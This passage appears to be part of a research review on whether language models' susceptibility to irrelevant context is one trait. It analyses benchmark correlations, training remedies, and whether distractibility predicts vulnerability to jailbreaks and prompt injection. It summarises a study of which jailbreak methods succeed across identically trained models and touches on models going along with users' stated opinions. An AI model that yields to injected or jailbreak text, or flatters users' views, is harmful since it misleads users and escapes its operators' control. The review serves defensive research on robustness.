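Measurement noise also weakens observed correlations. The observed correlation between two tests is roughly the true one multiplied by √(ρₐ × ρᵦ), where ρₐ and ρᵦ are the tests' reliabilities. If two performance drops have a true correlation of 0.6 and are each measured with a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation would be only about 0.3. A weak correlation can therefore mean that two weaknesses are separate or that the tests measured them badly, and readers can't distinguish these explanations if a study doesn't report reliability.

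A distractor that lowers every model's accuracy by a similar amount would be a poor way to rank models by distractibility. Psychologists found the same problem with the Stroop and flanker tasks, and Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) called it the reliability paradox. In the Stroop task, almost everyone does worse at naming a word's ink colour when the word names a different colour, so the effect is easy to replicate. But if people differ little in how much worse they do, the task doesn't rank them reliably.

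### Eight models on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran their gibberish tests on the same eight models with questions from four benchmarks, which allows a rough check on whether the models rank in the same order on each one. These are the models' instability scores in percentage points, with noise subtracted. The ranks in brackets run from most to least stable.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
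|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 2.4 (1) | 4.9 (3) | 2.4 (3) | 1.4 (4) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.6 (2) | 1.2 (1) | 1.8 (1) | 0.8 (1) |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.3 (3) | 5.6 (4) | 3.1 (4) | 1.0 (2) |
| gpt-5.4 | 4.6 (4) | 6.2 (5) | 2.3 (2) | 3.1 (7.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 (5) | 3.0 (2) | 6.9 (6) | 1.2 (3) |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.4 (6) | 6.6 (6) | 4.7 (5) | 2.5 (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.9 (7) | 13.6 (8) | 7.0 (7) | 3.1 (7.5) |
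| Mistral Large 3 | 8.3 (8) | 11.3 (7) | 9.6 (8) | 2.7 (6) |

Spearman's rank correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the differences going down the table are 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.86 for MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. For MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam it gives 0.61, after allowing for the tie.

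These high correlations are the best evidence in the gibberish tests for something like a trait, but they are very imprecise because only eight models were tested. The 95% interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, and the interval around 0.61 includes zero. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is also hard to interpret because no model got more than 13% of the questions right.

Capability doesn't seem to explain the agreement. Each model's accuracy without gibberish, averaged over the four benchmarks, is a crude measure of capability. More accurate models were slightly more stable, with rank correlations between accuracy and instability of −0.33 on MMLU-Pro and −0.21 on GPQA. Controlling for accuracy, the correlation between the two instability scores is (0.79 − 0.07) / (0.94 × 0.98), or 0.78, compared with 0.79 before. For SimpleQA it rises slightly, to 0.89. But accuracy with reasoning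 turned off or set to the minimum is a questionable measure of what these models can do, and eight models are too few for this control to rule out much.

The developer is a more serious confound. Four of the eight models come from OpenAI, and they take the top four places on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Even if the order within each group of four were random, the correlation would average 0.76. The actual correlation is exactly zero among the OpenAI models and 0.8 among the other four. Much of the overall 0.86 therefore reflects a single difference between OpenAI's models and the rest, which might come from how OpenAI trains its models or from how they respond to this prompt.

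The correlations also depend on the measure. For worst-tail degradation, the rank correlation with MMLU-Pro is 0.83 for both GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.29 for SimpleQA. The model gpt-5.4 changed rank the most, from the second-largest worst-tail loss of the eight models on MMLU-Pro to the smallest on SimpleQA.

All four columns use the same kind of distractor, so they can't show whether a model that resists gibberish also resists near-miss documents. Lee and colleagues' NoisyBench scores weakly suggest that it might not. Of the four larger models compared earlier, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost the least when a random document was added (6 points) and the most when a hard negative was added (23 points). The rank correlation between the two drops is −0.8, but with only four models, a negative correlation at least this strong would occur by chance one time in six.

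### The same models or the same questions

Irrelevant context can lower two models' accuracy by the same amount overall but cause them to fail on different questions.

Gibberish seems to reduce different models' accuracy on mostly different questions. For every pair of models, Zhang and colleagues correlated the changes in accuracy on individual questions. The average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro (interval −0.02 to 0.02) and SimpleQA. Noise weakens these correlations, but only overwhelming noise would hide a substantial one this completely. They also compared the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions on which each model lost the most accuracy. By their figures, in a set of 500 questions, two models would typically share about eight of their worst 50, compared with about five by chance.

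Model rankings can be highly correlated even when there is no correlation across models in which questions gibberish affects. How much gibberish disturbs a model could be a stable property of that model, while which questions it affects could depend on details of training that other models don't share. A list of the questions that one model fails under gibberish would be nearly useless for finding another model's weak points.

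Within a single model, different kinds of irrelevant text affected some of the same questions, but a shared baseline may have inflated the correlations of 0.37 and 0.24 for gpt-5.4. Each change is measured from the runs without added text. If the same runs served as the baseline for every kind of text, and the model happened to do badly on a question in those runs, every kind of text would appear to help on that question. With equal numbers of runs and no real effect, this would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation of 0.70 for Olmo-3-7B doesn't have this problem, so it is safer evidence of overlap.

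Correlations between models are much higher for jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 models of a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of training data. The three models in each set differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They collected 20 responses from each of the resulting 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they correlated how often the two failed to refuse each prompt, and corrected the correlation for unreliability with the formula above.

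| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The training data but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

The title is true, but a correlation of 0.811 still means that models trained on the same data with different seeds fail on many of the same prompts. Part of that agreement is trivial, because some jailbreak methods are stronger than others and some requests are easier to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed both effects from a subset of the prompts, the gap in correlation between models that share a run and models that share only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Which combinations of method and request work on a model therefore depends much more on chance than the raw correlations suggest.

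Their figures can't be compared directly with the zero correlation for gibberish. A failure rate partly reflects how strong the prompt is against all models, whereas a change in accuracy subtracts out the difficulty of the question. A closer comparison would correlate how much each model's refusal rate changes when a jailbreak method is added to a plain request.

The study also shows that a small set of attacks can be misleading. When two models were trained on the same data with different seeds, the most effective of 91 jailbreak methods was the same for both in only 27% of pairs. By contrast, the choice of training data accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rate between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. Correlations between jailbreaks and distractibility should therefore use an average over many prompts, since a handful would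 mostly measure the chance effects of one training run.

### Agents and reworded prompts

A test with more recent models found almost no agreement between tasks. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, gave ten models 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work such as investment banking, and Toolathlon covers the use of software tools. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the descriptions of the tools by removing information, adding irrelevant information, or making some of it wrong. Every model did worse on both benchmarks. These are the losses of four of them, as a share of their original scores:

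| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.5% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.6% | 23.6% |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.05, or −0.41 if we measure the losses in points instead. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness in the environment where they plan to use a model. That advice is sensible whatever the true correlation is.

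The result is weaker evidence against a distractibility trait than it looks, because the published totals combine irrelevant information with missing and incorrect information, which are different problems. Irrelevant information did the most harm of the three on APEX-Agents, and missing information did the most on Toolathlon. The scores are also noisy. GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 original Toolathlon tasks (16%), and its loss was 55.6%. If it had solved three, the loss would have been about 41%. With ten models and such noisy scores, the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

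Capability explained little here either. More capable models tended to lose less, but the association was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 4.4% on APEX-Agents, although its capability score is within one point of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Size may predict losses even less well. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in maths problems in several languages, reports no clear relation between a model's size and its loss of accuracy.

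Reward models score other models' responses during training. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that reward models vulnerable to one broad class of text changes also tended to be vulnerable to another, although the strength of the correlation varied a lot between subjects. This is some evidence of a shared weakness, but general quality could also explain it, because a poor reward model would do badly with both. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to the prompt affected six open-weight language models unevenly enough to alter their ranking. When the prompt included worked examples, even the mildest changes altered the ranking on about half of the tasks.

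### Does accuracy explain consistency?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness is mostly a result of being good at a task rather than a property of the model. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions. The versions differed in wording, worked examples, sampling settings or noise such as a random string. A model counted as consistent on a question only if its outputs agreed across all 24. Across the combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

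This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. But on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, all nine models were more consistent than their accuracies of 95–97% would imply. If their errors had fallen at random across the 24 versions, they would have been consistent on only 33–54% of the reviews, but they were consistent on 81–94%.

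The 92.4% is often less relevant to the question of a trait than it sounds, because each point in the analysis is one model on one dataset, and the datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science. An invented example shows why this matters. All figures are in percent:

| Model | Easy task: accuracy | Easy task: consistency | Hard task: accuracy | Hard task: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
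| A | 96 | 94 | 50 | 34 |
| B | 96 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 96 | 86 | 50 | 26 |

Accuracy explains about 99% of the variance in consistency here, because nearly all of that variance comes from the difference between the easy task and the hard one. But A is more consistent than B, and B more than C, on both tasks, and accuracy explains none of these differences between models.

In the real results, models with similar accuracy sometimes differed widely in consistency. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions in BoolQ, a reading test, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their accuracies were one point apart. On MMLU, they differed by about 40 points in consistency and six in accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge these cases but consider such effects modest next to the overall trend. They are, but a test for a trait has to compare models on the same task.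 It would also need to add irrelevant content, which only a few of the 24 versions do.

### Interference and inhibition

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested whether it matters if competing material comes before or after the answer. The order should matter little if susceptibility to such material is a single weakness. Models read long lists of updates in which each of 46 categories, such as visual art, received a value ("impressionism") and then up to 299 replacements ("baroque" and so on), with the categories mixed together. They then had to give either the first value of each category, with later values interfering, or the latest, with earlier values interfering.

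Across 39 models, scores for recalling the first value despite later ones had a correlation of 0.21 with scores for recalling the latest value despite earlier ones (95% interval −0.11 to 0.49). OpenAI's o1 had the highest score for first values and ranked 35th for latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 did nearly as well on both. When asked for the first value, models' most common error was to give no value. When asked for the latest, it was to give an earlier value from the right category.

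The weak correlation is decent evidence for two separate weaknesses, but unreliable scores could have lowered it. With at least 200 values per category, accuracy in recalling the latest values switched between above 85% and below 5% from one session to the next. One published result also looks wrong, because GPT-5 and o1 have the same overall score for recalling first values, although accuracy on the longest lists was 38% for GPT-5 and 100% for o1.

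Controlling for model size could greatly change the correlation between the two scores. Size explained 49% of the variance in recalling first values (a correlation of about 0.70) and 6% for latest values (about 0.24, positive or negative). If larger models were slightly better at recalling latest values, the partial correlation between the two scores would be about 0.06. If they were slightly worse, it would be about 0.55. The paper's introduction mentions effects in opposite directions, but its results treat size as having no effect on latest values. Controlling for a third variable can strengthen a correlation, so a weak raw correlation doesn't by itself show that the two scores are unrelated.

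Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar question in people, whether inhibition (the suppression of unwanted responses and information) is one ability. Friedman and Miyake (2004) tested 220 adults and concluded that resisting distractors and holding back a habitual response are closely related, but that neither is related to resisting interference from earlier material. Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) found so little in common among inhibition tasks that they asked in their title whether we should stop thinking about inhibition. Differences in performance between conditions can be unreliable measures, so part of the dispute is whether the tasks measure separate abilities or measure one ability badly.

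CogBattery applies a version of this test to models. Hou and colleagues put their 13 tasks into five groups, including a cognitive control group that contains the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks. Across 54 models, tasks in the same group correlated no more strongly than tasks in different groups. Using the groups slightly improved predictions of scores for model families left out of the analysis, but about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Poor reliability probably doesn't explain these results, because nearly all the tasks had reliabilities above 0.86. In simulations where the grouping was as strong as in one sample of 345 people, the real groups almost always beat at least 95% of the random ones.

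In the CogBattery scores, the strongest pattern was again a general dimension, which accounted for 39% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. The main limitation for studying distractibility is that these analyses used overall accuracy on the Stroop and flanker tasks, including the items without any conflict. A model's score therefore reflects both its resistance to the distracting word and its ability to follow the instructions. The researchers avoided difference scores because of their low reliability, so it remains unknown whether resistance to distraction, measured separately, correlates with performance on other tasks.

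### Safety is not one dimension either

Even a well-established distractibility trait could not predict "safety" in general if safety consists of several unrelated things. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks. They estimated an ability score for each model on each benchmark with a method from educational testing that takes account of how hard each item is and how well it separates strong from weak models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in these scores across 134 models and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well:

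- Refusal strictness covers three benchmarks of harmful requests, along with a test of unnecessary refusals that correlates negatively with them. Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a set of health questions, and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

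The analysis may have produced three factors partly because of how the benchmarks were scored. Of the eight benchmarks, the researchers scored only AdvBench and the health questions by searching responses for fixed phrases, so the contextual-harm factor could reflect that method as well as a kind of behaviour. Two of the factors also rest on only two benchmarks each. The main finding is more secure, because strict refusal and truthfulness differ too much to be one ability.

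Two tests of distractibility can correlate just because they use the same scoring program or the same style of added sentence. This could make distractibility look like a general trait when it isn't one. To show convincingly that the trait exists, researchers would need tests that have little in common apart from containing irrelevant text.

If distractible models are also easier to jailbreak, the reason might be that distracting context weakens the effect of their safety training. They might also refuse fewer requests in general, including harmless ones. Researchers would have to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests to tell the difference.

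### The link to jailbreaks and injections

A search found no published study that correlated models' distractibility on maths problems with their failures on jailbreaks, prompt injections or retrieved documents. The closest is *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), which inserts irrelevant thoughts into models' reasoning and then uses a similar method to insert harmful questions.

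The study would need several features that the existing ones lack:

- It should include enough models. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Models from one family are not independent, and Costa and colleagues found that the steadiness of a model's moral ratings depended almost entirely on its family. Thirty versions of three models would therefore count for much less than 30 unrelated ones.
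- It should use several kinds of distractor, such as in-topic sentences, audited no-op clauses, gibberish and hard negatives. Each model should also answer the unaltered questions the same number of times, so that the researchers can subtract noise and calculate reliability.
- It should keep the security tests separate from the distraction tests. Jailbreaks that work by adding irrelevant text would build in the correlation, and misleading documents need their own score.
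- It should measure capability on benchmarks without distractors, and harmless refusals alongside harmful ones. All models should have comparable reasoning settings, since even a little reasoning reduced the effect of gibberish considerably.

The researchers would first test whether one factor fits the distraction scores, and then whether that factor predicts each security score in model families they had left out of the analysis. The main comparison would be with predictions from capability alone. Capability might predict poorly, since it was only weakly related to attack success in the injection competition, so distractibility could do better.

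A real correlation between distractibility and vulnerability to prompt injection could still be too weak to rely on when choosing which models to test. Suppose a developer uses an inexpensive distractibility test on a large group of models and picks the most distractible quarter for expensive security tests. With a correlation of 0.3, about 38% of the chosen models would be among the most vulnerable quarter, compared with 25% under random selection. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 48%, so the distractibility test would still miss about half of the most vulnerable models.

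## Experiments that try to make models ignore irrelevant material

Methods for reducing distraction can also test what causes it. If training a model to resist one kind of distractor also helps it resist a kind not used in training, both probably affect the model through the same weakness. As with longer reasoning, the accuracy drop caused by distractors has to shrink, because higher accuracy on distracting prompts could just mean that the model improved overall.

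### Instructions, examples and repeated attempts

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tried three simple remedies on GSM-IC. They told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions". They put a distractor into the worked example, so that Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa and Liz has 4 peaches, and the solution adds up the apples without mentioning the peaches. They also sampled 20 answers to each problem and took the most common one. These are the accuracies of code-davinci-002 on the altered problems, in percent:

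| Remedy | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 77.5 | 54.4 |
| Instruction to ignore | 77.8 | 80.6 | 56.7 |
| Example with a distractor | 76.8 | 80.7 | 62.2 |
| Instruction and example | 78.1 | 82.8 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote of 20 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 74.6 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the instruction to ignore irrelevant material recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost, or about a quarter. It should have recovered most of them if the model used stray facts only because it assumed that every detail in a problem matters.

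Both prompt changes also helped a little on other material. The irrelevant sentence in the example, about Liz's peaches, is on the topic of the problem, but the example also raised accuracy on problems with off-topic sentences, by 2 to 7 points depending on the prompt. The instruction raised accuracy by 1 to 2.6 points on questions about long football reports, which naturally contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Neither change affected scores on ordinary GSM8K problems much.

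Voting helped much more. With chain-of-thought prompting, the majority vote among 20 answers was correct for 88.1% of the problems, while at least one of the 20 was correct for 99.7%. Even if each attempt had only an independent 25% chance of being right, the right answer would turn up at least once in 20 attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.75²⁰, which is also 99.7%. But if the distractor led half of the attempts to the same wrong answer, such as $960 for Maria's soap, that answer would usually win the vote. Reaching 99.7% would require a reliable way to pick out the right answer from the 20.

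Voting across several attempts reduced distraction as well as ordinary error. With chain-of-thought prompting, it raised accuracy on the plain problems only from 95% to 96%, while the drop caused by distractors shrank from 22.6 points to 7.9. Many of the wrong answers on problems with distractors must therefore have been occasional errors that other attempts outvoted. Even so, the best combination of prompt and voting solved only 45 of the 100 base problems regardless of which sampled distractor was added.

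Telling models to ignore irrelevant text has helped less in later experiments. In *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat such an instruction on GSM-IC problems and saw no consistent improvement. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered 12.5% of 200 questions correctly when told to use retrieved text only if it helped, 12.0% when told to answer from the text, and 19.5% when given no retrieved text. In the moral experiments, a similar instruction helped Qwen but not Llama or Gemma. The instruction may fail because a model cannot tell which text is irrelevant, or cannot stop that text from affecting its answer.

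### Removing the text before answering

Weston and Sukhbaatar's own method, System 2 Attention, takes the irrelevant text away. It has two steps:

1. The model receives the whole prompt x and rewrites it as x′, keeping only the parts that are related to the question and useful for answering it.
2. The model answers from x′ without seeing x.

In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and then adds 10, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in an equation and answered that Mary has 328 pieces of candy. When it rewrote the problem before answering, it left out Max and correctly answered 25. Across GSM-IC, rewriting the problem first raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points with randomly chosen distractors and about 10 with in-topic ones (from 51.7% to 61.3%).

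The same method, with a different rewriting prompt, also made the model less likely to go along with a user's opinion. Weston and Sukhbaatar took 200 factual questions and added remarks such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". The model got 62.8% right with the remarks, 80.3% when it rewrote the prompt first, and 82.0% without the remarks. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that distraction and this kind of agreement may have the same root cause. The result is weak evidence for that, because deleting a remark prevents any harm it could do, whatever the mechanism, so the method could work against both weaknesses even if they were unrelated.

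Deletion can also remove something the answer depends on. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems without distractors and 70% with them. A filter that removes every distractor but also deletes a necessary fact from a share d of the problems leaves an accuracy of at most (1 − d) × 80%. If d is more than 12.5%, the model would have done better with the distractors left in. The model doing the filtering is also the one that has trouble judging relevance. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes made copying mistakes, such as cutting off the end of a long poem, but they didn't measure how often.

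One safeguard against deleting too much is to show the model both versions of the prompt in the second step. On the questions with opinions, this gave up part of the benefit, lowering accuracy from 80.3% to 74.5%, because the model saw the unwanted remark again.

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) shows that cutting too much text can make answers worse. It compared full documents with a compact selection of passages on 200 questions derived from HotpotQA, which need facts from more than one place. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.733 with the full text and 0.590 with the selection, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. Two other models also did worse with the selection. On a set of constructed examples, however, the selection did better than the full text. Cutting helps when the selection reliably keeps the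 evidence, but it is more likely to leave out something necessary when the answer depends on several facts.

### Training on problems with distractors

Training could teach a model to ignore distractors without removing them. Yang and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B on 30,000 GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps. They prepared versions of the training set with no distractors, with few ("light"), more ("medium") or many ("hard"), and with a mixture. Then they tested the models on new problems within that range and on longer ones of 16 to 22 steps. The figures are the percentages of problems in which every step was correct:

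| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, plain | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, plain | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Training on hard distractors cut the accuracy drop from 46 points to about 4 on problems within the training range, with no loss of accuracy on problems without distractors. So even a model with one billion parameters can learn to pick out the relevant information in this kind of text.

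The gain on longer problems is less impressive. Training with hard distractors raised accuracy there from 13.2% to 18.6%, but it also raised accuracy on long problems without distractors by 2.8 points, so about half of the 5.4-point gain doesn't come from resisting distraction. These problems are hard mainly because they are long. For the model trained on the mixture, most of the gain comes from problems just outside the range. At 16 steps, it solved 33.3% of the problems with distractors, compared with 22.0% for the model trained without any. At 20 steps, the figures were 10.0% and 9.0%.

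Training with light or medium distractors lowered accuracy on plain problems within the range by 13 to 15 points, and on long problems these models did worse than the model trained without distractors. Yang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes more from the distractors' difficulty than from their variety. That fits the ranking of the models trained with distractors, but it doesn't explain why training with a few distractors should be worse than training with none. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether the pattern is stable.

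Yang and colleagues then added a tree search, in which the model proposes several continuations of a partial solution and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each one. The search keeps the best-scoring continuations, extends them and repeats. They trained the process reward model on solutions into which they had inserted irrelevant quantities and arithmetic errors, so that it would give such steps low scores.

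On the longer problems with distractors, the search raised the accuracy of the model trained on hard distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%. The model trained on medium distractors gained the most, 6.3 points. But the search barely helped the model that most needed it, the one trained without distractors. That model had lost 46 points within the training range, and the search raised its accuracy there only from 35.9% to 36.4%. A search can only choose among the steps a model proposes, and perhaps this model seldom proposed the right one. The search seems to help more with long solutions than with distraction.

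The "out of distribution" problems in these experiments have more steps than the training problems, but they use the same shops, sentence templates and way of building distractors. The results therefore don't show whether the training would help with a no-op clause or a near-miss document.

### Rewarding the use of the right source

Lee and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of tasks. Their dataset, NoisyInstruct, starts from questions on mathematics, coding, science, conversation, safety and other subjects. Each item combines a question and its answer with a hint, a distractor, both or neither. The hint is useful background that doesn't reveal the answer. NoisyInstruct uses the same three kinds of distractor as NoisyBench, but the researchers took them from other sources or generated new ones.

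Lee and colleagues first tried supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. This worked well for GSM-DC but usually made models worse on NoisyBench. With hard negatives in the prompt, training lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's average over the eleven scores from 50.3 to 33.7. They attribute such losses to catastrophic forgetting, where training on new examples damages abilities a model already had.

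Reinforcement learning did better. The method samples several answers to each question, scores them, and makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If only the final answer is rewarded, a model can get the full reward without ignoring the irrelevant material. Suppose that of three answers to a question, one uses the hint and is correct, one is sidetracked by the distractor but is correct from memory, and one is wrong. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so training reinforces the first two equally. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since it may come from distraction or from not knowing the subject.

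The rationale-aware reward adds a score for finding the right material. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model checks that part against the reference. If the two rewards are simply added, the three answers above score 2, 1 and 0, so only the answer that used the hint is now above average. During training, the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell steadily.

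The gains differed a lot between tasks. These are ordinary averages of the published scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| Tasks | Untrained, no distractor | Untrained, hard negative | Answer reward, hard negative | Both rewards, hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | 56.3 | 18.4 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Mathematics, logic and science | 29.4 | 21.2 | 29.8 | 31.9 |
| Alignment | 76.6 | 51.0 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
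| Tool use | 23.1 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 16.5 |
| All eleven datasets | 48.5 | 26.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 |

Most of the overall improvement came from reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone. The additional reward helped most with alignment questions and tool use, but it lowered the score on all three retrieval datasets, where finding the right source should matter most. The paper reports a 306% gain for this model with hard negatives, but that is the rise in its harmonic mean, from 6.3 to 25.6, and the ordinary average rose by 58%.

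For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score with hard negatives rose by only 2.4 points, from 50.3 to 52.7. Its retrieval scores improved by about 5 points, but its tool use did not improve.

The results for the third model, Qwen3-4B, are hard to trust. The paper reports a 55.4% gain with random documents, but the trained model's eleven scores have a harmonic mean of about 44.6, not the printed 55.5, which makes the gain 25%. The untrained model's scores are also inconsistent. On competition mathematics with random documents, it scores 18.7 in the training results but 60.0 in the paper's main results. Its harmonic mean in the main results is 45.2, so measured against that, training brought no improvement. A different limit on reasoning length might explain the discrepancy. The 8B model's starting scores are the same in both places, which makes its gains more credible.

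Lee and colleagues report that training also raised scores on questions without distractors. Some of the gain with distractors is therefore general improvement. On the alignment questions, the trained 8B model did better with hard negatives than the untrained one did without them. Measuring resistance to distraction would require knowing how much distractors lower the trained model's accuracy on each task, and the paper doesn't give those figures.

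### The cost of ignoring context

A model that ignored every document and answered from memory would have an accuracy drop of zero, but it would be useless for questions about a company's files or yesterday's news. The arithmetic tests can't detect this failure, because the facts of each problem are in the prompt and a model that ignored them couldn't answer.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore also tests each question with correct context, where a model that has learned to discount all context will lose accuracy instead of looking robust. In the retrieval experiments, for example, the model trained on the most distracting passages did best when no passage had the answer but worse than the other models when one did.

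The choice of training questions can teach a model to ignore the documents it is given. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), citing Goyal and colleagues (2024), explains that a model relies more on memory after training on many questions it can already answer, because it can score well on them without reading the documents. Training on documents that contradict the model's memory makes it rely more on what it reads. But this could also make the model easier to mislead, because it may readily give up a correct belief when a false document contradicts it.

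Partly relevant documents make the training target harder to define. If nothing in the prompt bears on the question, the model should ignore it all, but if one sentence in a long page does, the model should find that sentence. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for treating both cases as a single objective, which leaves a tension between abstaining and extracting.

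### Does resistance carry over?

Researchers could measure transfer directly. Let G(a→b) be the number of points by which training on distractors of type a shrinks the accuracy drop on type b, beyond what the same training without distractors achieves. Then

transfer from a to b = G(a→b) / G(b→b)

Suppose training on hard negatives reduces the performance drop caused by hard negatives by 12 points, and training on gibberish reduces it by 3. The transfer from gibberish to hard negatives is then 3/12, or 25%. Transfer near 100% in both directions would suggest a single weakness. Transfer near zero would suggest separate skills, but less conclusively, because a model might learn to recognise the style of the training distractors without fixing a shared weakness.

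The training studies don't provide these numbers, because they mostly test models on the kinds of distractor used in training. GSM-DC comes closest, but it varies only the number of distractors in a problem. The model trained on problems with few distractors scored 67.2% on problems with few and 60.6% on problems with many, while the model trained on problems with many scored 78.4% and 76.3%, respectively. Training on many distractors therefore carried over to problems with few better than the reverse, though all the problems were of a single style.

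The best evidence for a shared weakness comes from remedies that helped on tasks they weren't designed for. Masking ten attention heads that researchers had chosen using simple factual prompts also helped on other tasks, though unevenly. The example with the irrelevant peaches also helped models ignore irrelevant shoe sizes. The NoisyInstruct gains on new tasks are weaker evidence, because the models had already seen those kinds of distractor and part of the improvement wasn't specific to ignoring them.

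The results of supervised training suggest that the skill of ignoring irrelevant material is task-specific. Training worked very well when the same program generated the training and test problems, but mostly failed when the test tasks were different. The success of the defence against planted tasks could be equally narrow.

*BELIEFRAG* (2026) found that ignoring irrelevant passages is easier than resisting plausible false ones, and concluded that robustness to one doesn't imply robustness to the other. The difference in difficulty alone doesn't show this, because false passages could be a harder test of the same ability. The paper also found that its estimate of whether the evidence could answer a question was less reliable for web snippets than for Wikipedia, so the ability to judge evidence may also depend on the source.

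Some training may not require models to judge relevance. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training prompts with one to three decoy instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, each in its own labelled block. The correct output is the same whatever the decoys are, and a separate block names the instruction and data to use, so a model can succeed by following the label. This would be useful in software that can label its inputs, but it wouldn't help with an irrelevant sentence about Claire's father inside the block the model is supposed to read.

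A stricter test would train a model only to ignore irrelevant facts, then try it on a less similar kind of distraction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) has a suitable benchmark, DistractionIF, whose reference texts contain leftover editorial comments, copied conversations and other fragments that look like instructions but aren't meant for the model. Nobody planted them to do harm, so they fall between stray facts and prompt injections. If training on irrelevant facts made a model less likely to obey an old editorial comment, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared weakness than another gain on arithmetic.
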